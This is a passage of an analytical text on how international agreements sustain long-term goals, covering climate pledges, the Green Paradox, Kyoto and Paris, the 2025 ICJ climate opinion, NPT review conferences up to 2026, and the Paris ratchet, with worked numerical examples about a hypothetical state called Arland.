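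Real pledges have similar gaps. According to Sprinz and Tørstad, Green and colleagues (2025) found major ambiguities about timing, legal status and responsibility for delivery in the net-zero targets of countries, regions, cities and large companies. Tørstad and Wiborg (2024) argue that such ambiguity damages credibility because it makes it hard to hold a government to account or enforce its promise.

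For example, Arland's government enforces its emission limit only if it expects to lose more than 30 in trade or reputation by granting a waiver. Suppose it would lose 50 if others proved a breach. If the limit is clear enough for them to prove a breach nine times out of ten, the government expects to lose 45 by granting a waiver, so it enforces the limit. If vague wording means they could prove a breach only half the time, the expected loss falls to 25 and the government grants the waiver.

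Negotiators often choose vague wording because it is all they can agree on. Higham argues that net zero is an aspiration and not yet a norm, so some methods of securing compliance with norms will not work on it. Higham also warns of greenwashing, where companies or governments use the goal to look better than they are, and calls for wider use of firmer standards.

### The Green Paradox

Even a clear and credible target can do harm before it takes effect. Fossil fuel producers who expect strict limits later may extract and sell more now, a possibility known as the Green Paradox.

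Suppose competing owners have 100 units of oil to sell over two periods and can extract it at no cost. The price in each period is 100 minus the number of units sold in that period, and interest rates are zero. The owners sell in whichever period the price is higher until the two prices are equal, so they sell 50 units in each. Governments then announce a tax of 20 per unit for the second period. In response, the owners sell 60 units at a price of 40 before the tax begins and 40 units at a price of 60 afterwards, of which they keep 40 per unit after tax. The tax brings emissions forward without reducing the total.

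The result changes if each unit costs 60 to extract. Without the tax, owners sell 40 units in each period and leave 20 in the ground, because selling more would push the price below their costs. The tax reduces sales in the second period to 20 units and has no effect on the first.

Empirical research suggests that conditions like these are common. Sprinz and Tørstad cite Jensen and colleagues (2015), who found that high long-term extraction costs, limited short-term capacity to pump more, and subsidies for renewable energy often weaken the paradox. The size of the effect therefore depends on the fuel and on the policies that accompany the announcement. A treaty can also prevent a rush by capping output from the start, as the Montreal Protocol did years before its deeper cuts were due.

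### Binding targets under Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is the main attempt to reduce greenhouse gases through binding national targets. The 2025 climate opinion circulated by the United Nations describes how it worked. Kyoto set individual limits for 37 developed countries and economies in transition and for the European Union. Together they had to cut their emissions to an average of 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008–2012. A monitoring system tracked their progress, and a state that exceeded its limit could be in breach of international law. Developing countries had no numerical limits, because the parties expected the countries that had contributed most to the problem to act first.

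Kyoto also had penalties for non-compliance, but it bound only the states that accepted it. The United States never ratified it, which Browne (2025), in *The Paris Agreement's weakness is also its strength*, attributes to Senate fears that the protocol would treat the country unreasonably and harm its economy. Canada ratified it but later withdrew. The parties have set no targets for the years after 2020.

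Under the Paris Agreement, by contrast, each party writes its own pledge. The agreement entered into force within a year and attracted 195 parties, according to the European research project ENSURED (2025). Browne sees this design as a response to Kyoto's failure. Kyoto's targets were legally binding, but they were also set through negotiation and exempted developing countries, so comparing the two agreements cannot show how much each feature affected participation. A flexible agreement also does not guarantee that states will stay. Legal Planet, an environmental law blog, reports that President Trump is withdrawing the United States from the UN climate convention itself.

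### Compliance and depth

A good compliance record may be a poor measure of what a treaty has achieved, as Barrett's account of shallow treaties suggests. Suppose that without any treaty Arland would make 6,000 tonnes of its solvent in 2040, because a substitute is getting cheaper. If a treaty limits production to 5,800 tonnes and Arland makes exactly that much, Arland complies fully and the treaty has prevented 200 tonnes. If the limit is 2,000 tonnes and Arland makes 3,000, Arland is in breach, but the treaty has prevented 3,000 tonnes.

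George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They defined an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Like Barrett, they argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

The article was a response to scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who argued that states usually intend to comply. They attributed most breaches to unclear rules, limited capacity or the time that change takes, and concluded that helping a state is often better than punishing it. The plant protection treaty fits this account, since many African governments lacked the technical capacity to carry it out.

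The case of acid rain better fits the argument of Downs and his co-authors. European emissions of acid-producing gases fell by 45 per cent between 1980 and 1994, but scholars largely agree that most governments would have made their cuts anyway. The rules on tanker equipment show that states can also comply widely with costly obligations. But the United States had threatened to act alone through its ports, which supports the claim that deep commitments need enforcement.

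Benveniste and colleagues found a similar pattern across their wider set of treaties. Of those with binding technical targets, 43 per cent received the highest grade for specificity, compared with 17 per cent of those without. For ambition, the figures were 21 and 52 per cent. States seem to make more specific but less ambitious promises when those promises are binding. However, the problem a treaty addresses may also influence whether states choose binding targets, so the figures do not prove that making a goal binding would weaken it.

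Deeper obligations can also reduce participation. Twenty states that each cut 30 units more than they otherwise would achieve as much as sixty states that each cut 10 more. Which agreement is better depends partly on how each one changes over time. An agreement that starts with modest obligations can strengthen them later, as the ozone parties did when they moved from a partial cut to a full phase-out. The trade-off is also less severe if states can accept different targets, because the most reluctant member then doesn't set the level for everyone. The Paris Agreement allows different targets, but leaves each state to decide how much it will do.

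### What states owe when they write their own pledges

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice considered how much freedom the Paris Agreement gives states over their pledges. According to Burri (2025), in *The ICJ's Opinion on Climate Change*, 98 states and 13 international organisations took part in the case, and the judges were unanimous on every point. The opinion is non-binding, as China Daily noted, but it interprets treaties that bind their parties.

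The Court found that each party has an obligation of result to prepare, submit and maintain its pledges, or NDCs. Carrying out a pledge is only an obligation of conduct, but the party's measures must be reasonably capable of achieving what it promised.

Suppose Arland pledges a 40 per cent cut in emissions and achieves 30. If it passed and enforced suitable laws but a drought shut down its hydroelectric dams, it has probably met its obligation. It has not met the obligation if it never passed the laws. Even if a recession brought emissions down by the full 40 per cent, Arland could still be in breach for having done nothing.

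The Court rejected some states' argument that they could decide for themselves what to put in their pledges (NDCs). Under the Paris Agreement, each new NDC "will" go further than the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition", and the Court read this as a requirement. Each pledge must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal, which the Court took to be 1.5°C, and all the pledges together must be capable of achieving it. The standard for each state varies with its past emissions, level of development and national circumstances.

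The Court gave no formula for combining these factors. If three states need to cut 60 units between them and pledge 15, 15 and 20, their pledges fall 10 units short, but each state can argue that the others should make up the difference.

Rajamani acted as counsel for Vanuatu in the case but questions parts of the Court's reasoning in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*. The decisions that the Court cited in support of 1.5°C also reaffirm the original range, which starts at "well below 2°C". Negotiators used "shall" for binding duties in eleven of the nineteen provisions on cutting emissions, so their choice of "will" was deliberate. Rajamani reads "will" as a strong expectation short of an obligation. Rajamani finds the case for standards on the content of pledges more convincing, partly because it also draws on climate science and on states' general duty to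 prevent environmental harm.

That duty belongs to customary international law, which arises from the general practice of states and can bind them without a treaty. The Court rejected some high-emitting countries' argument that the climate treaties took precedence in defining their obligations, according to IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025). A state that stays out of the Paris Agreement therefore still has some legal duties on climate change.

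No body under the Paris Agreement can apply the Court's standard to an individual pledge. Rajamani explains that the agreement's technical experts may not judge whether a pledge is adequate, and that its five-yearly assessment covers only collective progress. By April 2025 the compliance committee had opened cases on 171 parties over their duty to submit a pledge, but its rules forbid it to consider what a pledge contains.

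This leaves the opinion's effect largely to governments and national courts. The decisions of the November 2025 climate conference in Belém did not mention it, and among recent pledges only those of small island states refer to it. A Brazilian federal court relied on the opinion in a case about coal-fired power plants, but that ruling was overturned on appeal and a decision on the merits is pending. In January 2026 the Hague District Court cited the opinion in ruling that the Netherlands was acting unlawfully because its climate policy did not make an equitable contribution to limiting warming to 1.5°C.

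## Periodic review: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Where no court or regulator can enforce a long-term goal, parties often rely on periodic review. Sometimes they do so without requiring commitments to get stronger over time or checking what parties report. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have held review conferences since 1975.

The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. In return, Article VI commits every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline or intermediate steps.

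International inspectors check that members without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but there is no equivalent check on disarmament. A working paper published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes "the absence of a specific accountability mechanism" for disarmament and proposes fuller reporting as a substitute. The main occasion for holding the nuclear-weapon states to Article VI is therefore the review conference, which meets every five years and takes its decisions by consensus.

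### The bargain of 1995

The treaty took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years. Article X required a conference at the end of that term to decide, by majority, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. States without nuclear weapons could use the prospect of expiry to press for disarmament.

The United States and its allies wanted a permanent treaty. In *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, du Preez (2026) recalls that other governments proposed terms ranging from a single five-year extension to renewable periods of 25 years. Du Preez was one of the South African officials who first recommended renewable periods of about 15 years, each requiring a positive vote. Deputy President Thabo Mbeki rejected the idea because he thought the treaty too important to put at risk. South Africa instead proposed a permanent treaty with a set of disarmament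 principles and a stronger review process.

This became the basis of a package of three decisions and a resolution on the Middle East (Kimball and Rydell, *The NPT in 1995*, 2020). A Canadian ambassador summed up the aim as "permanence with accountability". One decision made the treaty permanent. Another set objectives, including a ban on nuclear tests, talks on ending the production of material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. The third added preparatory meetings in each of the three years before a review conference. The NPT Review and Extension Conference also called for reviews to "look forward as well as back" (*Decisions and resolution adopted by the Conference*, 1995).

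It is unclear how many parties supported making the treaty permanent. Canada collected signatures in favor from 103 of the 175 parties, but two campaign groups that studied delegations' statements counted only 63 to 73 clear supporters. The conference avoided a vote by agreeing that a majority existed. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, parties still disagree over whether the extension was conditional on the other decisions.

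*A subtle call to greatness* presents the outcome as a victory for American power over a large majority of the world's states. Du Preez found no evidence that American pressure had changed South Africa's position. But on either account the concessions were unequal. States without nuclear weapons permanently gave up the possibility that the treaty would expire, while the nuclear-weapon states made political promises that later governments could drop. This created a form of time inconsistency, because once the treaty was permanent, the nuclear-weapon states no longer had to keep those promises to secure its renewal.

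Du Preez accepts that making the treaty permanent "eroded the leverage" in Article X. That leverage was limited because a state that let the treaty lapse would also have freed its neighbours to build nuclear weapons. Suppose the treaty is worth 100 to such a state, and progress on disarmament a further 30. If a renewal vote raises the chance of progress by 20 percentage points, the state's expected gain is about 6. The vote leaves the state worse off if it also raises the chance of losing the treaty by more than about 6 percentage points. If the treaty had been renewable every 25 years, renewal would have come up at the 2022 conference, where du Preez thinks agreement may have been impossible.

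### What the Court said about Article VI

In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, at the request of the UN General Assembly. The judges split over whether international law could ever permit the use of nuclear weapons, but agreed unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament and bring them to a conclusion. The opinion's summary describes Article VI as "an obligation to achieve a precise result" by negotiating in good faith.

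The Court's reading is stricter than the usual rule. Burroughs (2026), a lawyer who campaigns for disarmament, explains that a duty to negotiate normally requires meaningful talks but not an agreement. Under the Court's reading, governments that negotiated forever without result would not meet their obligation.

But the Court set no date either, so at any conference a nuclear-weapon state can say that it is still working towards the result. It can also argue that other things must come first. In 2026 Russia told the conference that nuclear disarmament had to be part of "general and complete disarmament", which also covers conventional forces. Burroughs reads the Court's opinion as treating the two separately.

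### The promises of 2000 and 2010

The 2000 conference agreed on 13 "practical steps", including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals. Some steps were fairly specific. The parties called for the test ban treaty to enter into force soon, for a treaty on weapons material to be concluded within five years of starting talks, and for the United States and Russia to preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences.

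Two years later, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Implementation of the "13 Practical Steps on Nonproliferation and Disarmament"* (2002) found very little progress. President George W. Bush, who took office in 2001, did not plan to ask the Senate to reconsider its rejection of the test ban and had announced that the United States would leave the missile treaty. Talks on weapons material had not begun because China wanted parallel negotiations on outer space, which the United States opposed. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the United States could not reaffirm the 13 steps at the 2005 conference. A change of government was enough to undo much of the plan, as in Urpelainen's model of green and brown governments.

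In 2010 the parties adopted a plan of 64 actions. Gandenberger, Irsten and Acheson (2015), in *The NPT Action Plan*, graded each action by the progress made in almost five years:

| Part of the plan | Actions | Progress | Limited progress | No progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | 22 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Non-proliferation | 24 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Peaceful nuclear energy | 18 | 11 | 6 | 1 |

The grades come from a group that campaigns for disarmament. The three parts of the plan were also not equally demanding. Gandenberger and colleagues acknowledge that the non-proliferation actions mostly consisted of states continuing what they were already doing.

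*Implementation of the Conclusions and Recommendations for Follow-on Actions* (Mukhatzhanova, 2014), a separate assessment of the disarmament actions, also found very limited progress. Many of the measures that states took were already under way or planned before the conference. The United States and Russia, for instance, had signed New START, a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, a few weeks earlier. States made little or no progress on most actions that required a real change of policy. The five nuclear-weapon states met regularly, but the main project they publicized was a glossary of nuclear terms.

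The plan contained hardly any deadlines. The nuclear-weapon states treated it as a long-term programme, while many other governments expected results by 2015, and the text gave no basis for deciding which of them was right.

### Three failed conferences

The next three conferences ended without an agreed outcome. In 2015 the United States blocked the final document over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022, months after invading Ukraine, Russia objected to references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which its forces occupied.

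The 2026 conference in New York ran for four weeks and ended on 22 May. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft early and cut it from 13 pages to eight in search of a compromise. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats interviewed for the article said the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international inspection.

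Viet never put the draft to the conference, so no government had to block it openly. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an observer's account of the final day, Elbahtimy (2026) points out that a president can use a formal decision to expose the last objectors. Viet chose to remain neutral. The United States and Britain blamed Iran anyway, and Iran blamed the United States.

There were problems besides Iran. Viet had annoyed several European states, Japan and South Korea by dropping paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia, apparently because Russia objected. The five nuclear-weapon states had also worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. Elbahtimy saw little enthusiasm for the remaining text, even among the treaty's traditional supporters.

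The parties had meanwhile been trying to improve the review process. The 2022 conference set up a working group to do this (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The group could not agree, and the issue returned in 2026 as a section of the draft outcome. Earlier versions would have required the nuclear-weapon states to present reports on their progress in every five-year cycle and discuss them with the other parties. By the last day, the requirement covered only the next cycle, the session would be a "private plenary", and the words "interactive discussion" had been removed.

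Even the weaker version failed. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the United States proposed adopting the section as a separate decision after Viet announced that there was no consensus. Japan agreed, but Russia rejected the proposal and China objected to taking one part out of a package. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also lists Iran as an objector. The next conference, in 2031, will therefore work under much the same arrangements as the last.

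### Erosion or irrelevance

One reading of this history is that reviews without consequences weaken a goal. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026), by the head of the Arms Control Association, argues that neglect and intransigence are damaging the treaty's foundation. New START expired in February 2026, leaving the American and Russian arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. The language of the review documents has also weakened. In 2000 the nuclear-weapon states promised to eliminate their arsenals, whereas the final draft of 2026 called on them to engage in "constructive dialogue" that might help future discussions.

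The other reading is that reviews matter less than diplomats think, because the rules against acquiring nuclear weapons held even when review conferences failed. Chatham House, which is critical of the nuclear-weapon states, still calls the treaty's non-proliferation record impressive and notes that far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s. North Korea left the treaty and built nuclear weapons, but 191 states were parties when the 2026 conference closed, and their legal obligations did not depend on the conference's outcome.

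The second reading fits the non-proliferation rules better. Inspectors check compliance with those rules, and most states also gain security when their neighbours comply. Disarmament has relied much more on review, and its record is poor. The comparison is imperfect because giving up weapons is harder than not building them, but it suggests that review does little for a goal with few other supports.

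It is harder to show that failed reviews cause erosion. Hostility between the nuclear powers could explain both the failed conferences and the weaker promises. Du Preez blames the failures of 2015 and 2022 on a lack of commitment rather than on process. The conferences of 2000 and 2010 reached agreement, but governments still left most of the disarmament promises unfulfilled.

Damage may still appear late. Elbahtimy calls it "self-soothing" to argue that the treaty can manage without agreed outcomes, because the treaty's authority depends on governments continuing to invest in it. Du Preez warns that some governments may eventually withdraw. A long record of compliance would give little warning of this if they kept to the rules until they left.

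### What an effective review needs

A review can put pressure on a government only if others can tell whether the government has kept its promises. They can check this for Arland's limit of 5,000 tonnes of solvent in 2040, but the 2010 plan used phrases such as "continue efforts", which almost any government can claim to have satisfied. To make progress easier to judge, Mukhatzhanova turned many of the plan's actions into true-or-false statements, such as that a state had declared its surplus weapons material to inspectors. Governments could write such tests into the plan themselves, with dates.

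Someone other than the parties also has to apply the standard. Under the NPT, the nuclear-weapon states describe their own progress, and no official body assesses what they submit. Campaigners and researchers have done some of this work using public information, but Gandenberger and colleagues received only limited replies when they asked governments for more. The discussions proposed in 2026 would have let other parties ask questions, but would not have produced an independent judgement. Governments also tend to question rivals more closely than allies.

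The results must then reach the public even if the government concerned objects. Requiring consensus makes this unlikely in a large group. Flatoff and Kimball counted 130 states at the 2026 conference. If each state had an independent 1 per cent chance of rejecting a text, all 130 would accept it only about 27 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 130). Real objections are not independent, but the chance that a government facing criticism will object is far higher than 1 per cent.

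This may explain why the parties have found it easier to agree on plans than on an account of what they have done. In 1995 they adopted the package on extension but could not agree on the review. In 2010 they adopted the action plan by consensus but not the assessment of past performance, which the president issued on his own responsibility.

The European Leadership Network's *Pragmatic steps forward* recommends wider use of chair's summaries, which set out where the parties agree and disagree. The chair of the 2023 preparatory meeting drafted one but, after a few parties objected, withdrew it so that the meeting could agree on its procedural record. To prevent this, the rules would have to guarantee in advance that the summary will be published.

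A published finding would carry less weight than a text that the nuclear-weapon states had accepted, and some governments might respond by reporting less or rejecting precise targets. But the finding would give voters and other parties a common record to cite. The parties could still require consensus for new commitments without letting governments veto assessments of their existing ones.

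## The ratchet: rising pledges under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 combines review with a ratchet. Every five years, each party makes a new climate pledge, which should go further than its last one. Reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, leave each party's obligations unchanged. The Paris negotiators knew that the first pledges were much too weak, and later rounds were supposed to close the gap. *The Paris Agreement in the 2020s* (Sachs, 2019) reports that analysts expected warming of 2.7 to 3.5°C even if every government fully delivered on its first pledge.

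### The five-year cycle

The cycle starts from the treaty's goal of holding warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Countries write their own pledges, called nationally determined contributions (NDCs), and the treaty does not divide the necessary cuts among them. Most NDCs promise a percentage cut in emissions by a certain year, and many developing countries also list specific measures, such as Chile's promise to replant forests.

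*Timeline* (Yeo, 2016) sets out the planned schedule of pledges and reviews. Governments submitted their first pledges in the months before the Paris conference. They planned to take stock informally in 2018 and to submit new or updated pledges by 2020, but the pandemic delayed that round's conference until November 2021, in Glasgow. The first global stocktake, a formal assessment of collective progress, took place in 2023. It was meant to inform the third round of pledges, due in 2025, which set targets for 2035. The next stocktake is due in 2028 and the next pledges in 2030.

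Between rounds of pledges, parties report every two years on their emissions and their progress towards their pledges. Technical experts review the reports, and other governments can then ask questions. By November 2026, 140 parties had submitted a first report and experts had completed 112 reviews, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that governments never adopted. The treaty requires the compliance committee, which follows up on missing pledges and reports, to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", so it can ask for an explanation and offer help but cannot impose a penalty.

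Only some of these steps are legal duties:

| Step | Does a party owe it? |
|---|---|
| Submit a pledge every five years | Yes |
| Go further than the last pledge, with the "highest possible ambition" | Disputed, although the International Court of Justice read it as a requirement |
| Take measures at home with the aim of achieving the pledge | Yes |
| Achieve the pledge | No |
| Report on emissions and progress | Yes |
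| Let the stocktake inform the next pledge | Yes, but the treaty does not prescribe how |
| Strengthen a pledge between rounds | No, it is optional |

Sachs explains that the Obama administration insisted that the targets themselves be non-binding because binding ones would have needed US Senate approval.

On the strictest reading of the agreement, each pledge must be at least as ambitious as the last. The legal scholar Christina Voigt has argued that even a financial or political crisis would not entitle a party to promise less than before. Sachs thinks this reading relies too much on the treaty's text. A government that breaks the rule faces no penalty, so the ratchet works only if something outside the treaty gives governments a reason to comply.

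### The case against peer pressure

Many scholars expected that reason to come from other governments. Each party would see what the others promised and delivered, and would want to keep up or at least avoid embarrassment. Sachs calls this the "peer pressure proposition" and argues that peer pressure cannot sustain decades of rising pledges.

Part of the argument is that governments care about elections, growth and powerful industries as well as their reputation abroad. Missing a pledge does limited damage to that reputation if the pledge was never binding, and even less if a previous government made it. Nothing stops a country from offering a target it can easily meet and telling the others that it can do no more. Sachs gives the example of Russia, then the fourth-largest emitter, which was already meeting its 2030 target in 2019.

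Shaming governments over climate has also worked poorly. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol with emissions far above its limit and suffered few consequences. Within a few years, other governments welcomed it back to the Paris talks. Sachs argues that shaming works better on human rights because the norms are old and a few governments stand out for violating them. Every country burns fossil fuels, however, and the Paris Agreement does not define an acceptable amount. Sachs cites research by Amanda Murdie, who found that criticism from environmental groups can hurt a state's reputation, but that the state's response depends on how much cutting pollution would cost.

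Supporters of the ratchet also assumed that cuts would get easier as clean technology improved. Sachs doubted this in 2019 because 1,200 coal-fired power plants were then under construction, and their owners would lobby against climate policy for decades.

Other treaties offer evidence for both sides. The parties to the Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals began in 2001 with twelve substances that most of them had already banned, and later added more. But Sachs points out that the convention dealt with a narrow problem and that substitutes for the chemicals were available. The Ramsar Convention of 1971, which protects wetlands, began with voluntary commitments and remains shallow half a century later.

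Sachs acknowledges that the best evidence for peer pressure is the Paris conference, where more than 180 countries made pledges that nobody could have forced them to make. But those first pledges cost little, and other governments accepted them as valid opening offers. Later rounds would require steeper and more expensive cuts.

### Conditional co-operation

The reply to Sachs is that many people and governments are conditional co-operators, who contribute more when others do. In an experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues, participants chose how much money to put into a common pool. About half put in more when the others did, while about a third never contributed. Surveys have also found that people are more willing to support a climate agreement when more countries join it. If governments behave the same way, a round of pledges lets each of them see what the others are offering before it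 decides its next step.

A statistical study of the 2015 and 2021 pledges tested this idea. It covered 112 countries whose targets could be expressed as a percentage change in emissions from 2010. Of these, 73 strengthened their target, nine kept it the same and 30 weakened it. The median change was 14 percentage points among countries that strengthened their targets and 40 points among those that weakened them.

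The study then asked whether countries had responded to their peers. In simplified form, its equation was

2021 target = a + b × (own 2015 target) + θ × (average 2015 target of peers).

The average gave more weight to closer peers. If Arland does half its trade with a country that pledged a 40 per cent cut and half with one that pledged 20 per cent, its trade-weighted average is 30 per cent. The study also calculated an average weighted by how many international organisations each pair of countries had both joined. The equation includes each country's own first target, so the comparison is between countries that started with similar targets.

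The sign of θ distinguishes three accounts of climate politics. If governments take advantage of their rivals' efforts, θ should be negative. If they respond only to interest groups at home, it should be about zero. If they co-operate on condition that others do, it should be positive.

When a country's trading partners had pledged one percentage point more on average, its own new target was about one point stronger, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 1.6. But countries that trade with each other also tend to belong to the same organisations. When the study included the average pledges of both trading partners and fellow members, the effect of trade shrank and was no longer statistically significant, while the effect of shared membership remained significant in all but one version. The study's explanation is that governments which work together on many issues know each other's habits better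 and have more to lose by letting each other down.

This is evidence against the idea that countries respond to their competitors' promises by promising less. It does not resolve the dispute over free riding described earlier, because countries that match one another's promises can still all promise too little.

The finding also has weaknesses. Members of the same organisations often have similar incomes, politics and geography, and may have raised their targets for similar reasons without influencing each other. When the study allowed for differences between regions, the effect of shared membership stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant. The main weakness is that the study measured pledges rather than emissions, so it doesn't show whether governments that matched each other's pledges also matched each other's actions.

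Conditional co-operation could even explain why pledges stop rising. Suppose every country pledges a 10 per cent cut for its own reasons, plus half of the average cut pledged in the previous round. The first four rounds produce pledges of 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 per cent. Each increase is half the one before, so pledges never exceed 20 per cent. If elections after the third round reduce the part that countries pledge for their own reasons from 10 to 8 per cent, the fourth round produces only 16.75 per cent, less than the third round's 17.5.

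### The 2035 round

The round that began in 2025 was the first to follow a full global stocktake. Only 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced a target for 2035 by the end of September 2025, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had new pledges, according to the unadopted draft.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares pledges with the temperature goal every year in its Emissions Gap Report. According to the summary of the October 2026 edition, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), global emissions will fall by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035 if governments carry out their new pledges in full. The best pathway to 1.5°C that UNEP still considers available requires a cut of 45 per cent. The pledges also fall well short of the 24 per cent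 cut needed for a two-thirds chance of keeping warming below 2°C.

Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), published in November by an independent research project, reaches similar results by its own method. The two sets of projections for 2100 are:

| Assumption | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Governments continue current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| They also meet their 2030 and 2035 pledges | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
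| They also meet long-term targets such as net zero | 2.1°C | 2.1°C, or 1.9°C counting every announcement |

*World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (Al-Monitor, 2026) gives UNEP's middle figure, and Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who worked on the UNEP report, gives the lowest.

The pledges for 2030 and 2035 would lower warming by only 0.1 to 0.2°C compared with current policies. Most of the remaining improvement depends on mid-century promises, which today's governments will not have to keep. There was more optimism about the ratchet in 2021. The study of the first two rounds cited an estimate that the Glasgow pledges would hold warming to 1.9°C if fully carried out. Climate Action Tracker now reaches that figure only by assuming that governments keep every promise they have announced.

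Climate Action Tracker concludes that collective action has "essentially stalled" for five years, with progress in some countries cancelling out reversals in others. Its projection of warming under the 2030 and 2035 targets did not change in the past year. Its projection under current policies rose from 2.6 to 2.7°C, mostly because of better data.

UNEP's projection of warming under the pledges got worse. A year earlier it was 2.3 to 2.5°C, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). Rogelj attributes this year's worse outlook mainly to the reversal of climate policy in the United States. Climate Action Tracker had already removed the American pledge from its figures in 2025, after the US decided to withdraw, and estimated that this added 0.06 to 0.07°C. A single large country can therefore undo much of the progress made by a round of pledges.

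The longer record looks better. The unadopted COP31 draft credits the agreement with "significant collective progress" in lowering projected warming, from more than 4°C in some projections before 2015 to about 2.6°C if governments carry out their plans. However, solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts, and some of that growth would have happened without the agreement. The ratchet may have contributed to it, for example by making future demand for clean energy more certain, but warming projections cannot separate the ratchet's effect from that of growth that would have happened anyway.

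Sachs was too pessimistic about clean energy, which has become cheaper, but largely right that the technology would not be enough to drive pledges upwards. Sachs described two ways the agreement might fail in the 2020s. In a "Breakdown", it would remain the main forum for climate talks but have only a modest effect on emissions. In a "Breakup", countries would leave or abandon it. The agreement is closer to a Breakdown, since 167 parties are still submitting pledges.

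### A smaller gap and a worse outlook

UNEP measures the emissions gap as the difference between the emissions expected under the pledges and those in a pathway that meets the goal. The gap for 2035 is now 16 billion tonnes a year under the most generous reading of the pledges, which includes those that depend on foreign aid or other conditions. The gap would have been 25 billion with the previous year's pathway.

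Most of this apparent improvement comes from a change of benchmark. The old pathway kept warming within 0.1°C of the 1.5°C limit, but it assumed deep cuts had begun in 2020, which they had not. UNEP concluded in 2026 that the world could no longer follow it. The new pathway, which starts from 2025, has a two-thirds chance of limiting peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about an even chance of bringing it back to 1.5°C by 2100. To achieve this, countries would have to remove roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air during this century, and UNEP is not certain they can.

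Rogelj sums up the result as "A smaller gap but a worse future." Countries must now also cut emissions faster, by an average of 5.7 per cent a year until 2035, compared with 5 per cent a year from 2019 to 2030 under the earlier benchmark.

Any long review process can run into the same problem when a benchmark becomes unreachable. Keeping it no longer helps guide policy, but replacing it removes past failures from the measurement and lets a government present a narrowing gap as progress. UNEP dealt with this by publishing the figures for the old and new benchmarks side by side.

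### The incentive to start low

A ratchet may encourage weak pledges. If today's pledge becomes the minimum for every later one, a government has a reason to pledge less than it could deliver.

Suppose Arland's best emissions cut is 30 per cent in this round. In the next round, it is equally likely to be 45 per cent, if clean technology gets cheaper, or 15 per cent, if there is a recession. If Arland cuts by any other amount, its loss is the square of the difference. Without a ratchet, it pledges 30 per cent now and either 45 or 15 per cent in the next round.

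With a ratchet, a first pledge of p costs (30 − p)² now. If the recession comes, Arland is stuck with p when it would prefer 15, which costs a further (p − 15)². The expected cost is

(30 − p)² + ½(p − 15)²,

which is lowest when p is 25. Arland therefore opens with 25 per cent. If each pledge had to exceed the last by at least 5 points, as a rule of steady progression might require, the best opening would be only about 23 per cent.

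In this example, the ratchet adds nothing overall. Arland pledges 5 points less in the first round and, on average, 5 points more in the second, because a recession can no longer push its pledge below 25. A ratchet would need some other benefit to be worthwhile, such as giving investors a minimum they can rely on.

The temptation to start low also depends on whether governments expect anyone to enforce the ratchet. If Arland thought there was only an even chance that anyone would enforce the floor, it would open with 27 per cent. A government that expects no one to resist if it later weakens its pledge has no reason to start low, and may promise more than it intends to deliver. Since 30 of the 112 countries in the study weakened their targets in 2021, many governments probably do not treat the floor as firm.

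A government can also pledge little at first so that its later pledges look better. If others judge countries by how much they raise their pledges, a country that goes from 20 to 30 per cent looks better than one that goes from 35 to 37, even though the second pledges more in both rounds.

Some pledges look like low opening bids. Rogelj reports that countries on course to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than current trends would deliver. Such targets are common enough that Climate Action Tracker has a rule to use existing policies instead of a country's target when the target would allow more emissions. But free riding and pressure from domestic industries would also produce weak targets, so these cases do not prove that the ratchet causes them.

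Governments can also raise a pledge without lowering the emissions it allows. Many developing countries promise a cut relative to a forecast of their own emissions. Suppose Arland first promises 20 per cent below a forecast of 100 million tonnes, which allows it 80 million. Five years later it promises 25 per cent below a new forecast of 120 million. The percentage has gone up, but Arland may now emit 90 million tonnes.

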